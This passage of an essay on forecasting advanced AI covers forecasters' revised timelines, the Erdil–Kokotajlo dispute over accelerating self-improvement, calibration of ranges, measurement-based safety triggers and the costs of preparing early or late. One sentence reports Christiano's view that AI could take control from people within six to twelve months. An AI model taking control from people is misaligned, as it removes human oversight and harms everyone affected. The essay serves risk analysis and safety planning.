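Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. They may be right, but their new dates rely heavily on that conclusion. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's figure, the median date for AI systems that outdo the best human research team is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use the same recent measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

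Mowshowitz was not surprised and made only minor changes, noting that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He argued that anyone who made a major change must have been mistaken before. That goes too far, because even a calibrated forecaster sometimes meets unlikely evidence, but it is a fair criticism of people who keep having to revise their forecasts in the same direction.

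### Why Ege Erdil still says 2040

Several well-known forecasters moved to very early dates that month. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

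Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to one question. If the supply of chips stayed the same, could AI keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate? Imagine that the first doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings stays below

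12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

until some other limit intervenes. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements run out, progress slows down. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance to a long accelerating run in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

METR's estimate can't settle this, because it covers roughly a year and Anthropic's chip supply grew throughout. Erdil also made shorter-term predictions. He expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The laundry prediction, if correct, would end one of the longest-running overestimates in the record.

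### Planning without a reliable date

Forecasters can start by widening their ranges. For example, Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours. Her post on Planned Obsolescence gives a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The time horizon was five hours in January. Doubling every seven months would raise it to about 16 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months would raise it to about 37. Her range therefore covered the two known trends but left little room for a faster one. If the logarithm of her forecast follows a bell curve, she gave about a 1% chance to more than 100 hours, but seven weeks later her best guess was more than 100 hours. By Carlsmith's limit, a 1% probability should rise to 50% at most one time in fifty, so her original range was probably too narrow.

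It also helps to forecast each dangerous capability separately, because the past errors differ.

| Capability | Closest forecasts in the record | Direction of error | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Cybench | Underestimate | Defenders who respond |
| Helping a beginner with dangerous biology | Virology test and laboratory trial | Underestimate on paper, overestimate in the laboratory | Practical skill |
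| Automating AI research | Programming benchmarks, programmers' speed | Mixed | Choosing what to study |
| Acting in the physical world | Driverless cars, folding laundry | Mostly overestimates | Unusual situations |
| Resisting manipulation | Altered images | Slight overestimate | Attackers who try new methods |

If these errors continue, AI that can attack computer systems may arrive earlier than experts forecast, and AI that resists manipulation may arrive later. A single date for "dangerous AI" would not show this difference.

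Companies can also tie safeguards to measurements rather than dates, so that a precaution takes effect when a model reaches a certain level. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic study, thinks the company had already met it.

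That disagreement shows a weakness of such triggers, since someone has to decide when the measurement counts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Measurement is also getting harder as models outgrow the tests, a problem raised in the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

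Triggers don't remove the need to forecast, either. Suppose a company needs six months to test a model and put a safeguard in place, and the relevant ability doubles every d months. To be ready in time, it must set the trigger at a fraction of the dangerous level:

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(6/d)

If the ability doubles every seven months, the trigger should be set at 55% of the dangerous level. That falls to 35% if the ability doubles every four months, and to 12.5% if it doubles every two. A company that underestimates the pace will therefore set its trigger too high.

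Forecasters can help by agreeing in advance what a measurement would mean. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to do this. For one question, they estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Recording such answers makes it harder for people to dismiss a result after seeing it.

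Finally, being too early and being too late have different costs. Let e be the cost of each year that a safeguard is ready before it is needed, and l the cost of each year that it is late. The total expected cost is lowest if the safeguard is ready in the year by which the chance of needing it reaches

e / (e + l)

If being ready too late is as bad as being ready too early, the best year to aim for is the median year. If being late is nine times as bad, it is the year when the chance reaches 10%. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The same forecast can therefore justify preparing for 2027 or for 2047, depending on how much worse it is to be late than early.

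The ratio differs between precautions. Better security against model theft is fairly cheap and would be useful in any case, so a 10% chance of danger may be enough to justify it. Pausing AI development would delay whatever benefits AI brings, so justifying it might take a probability nearer 50%. On those figures, Erdil's 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% or more would both justify the security measures, but only Kokotajlo's would justify a pause. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, while Erdil thinks it is too early for one.
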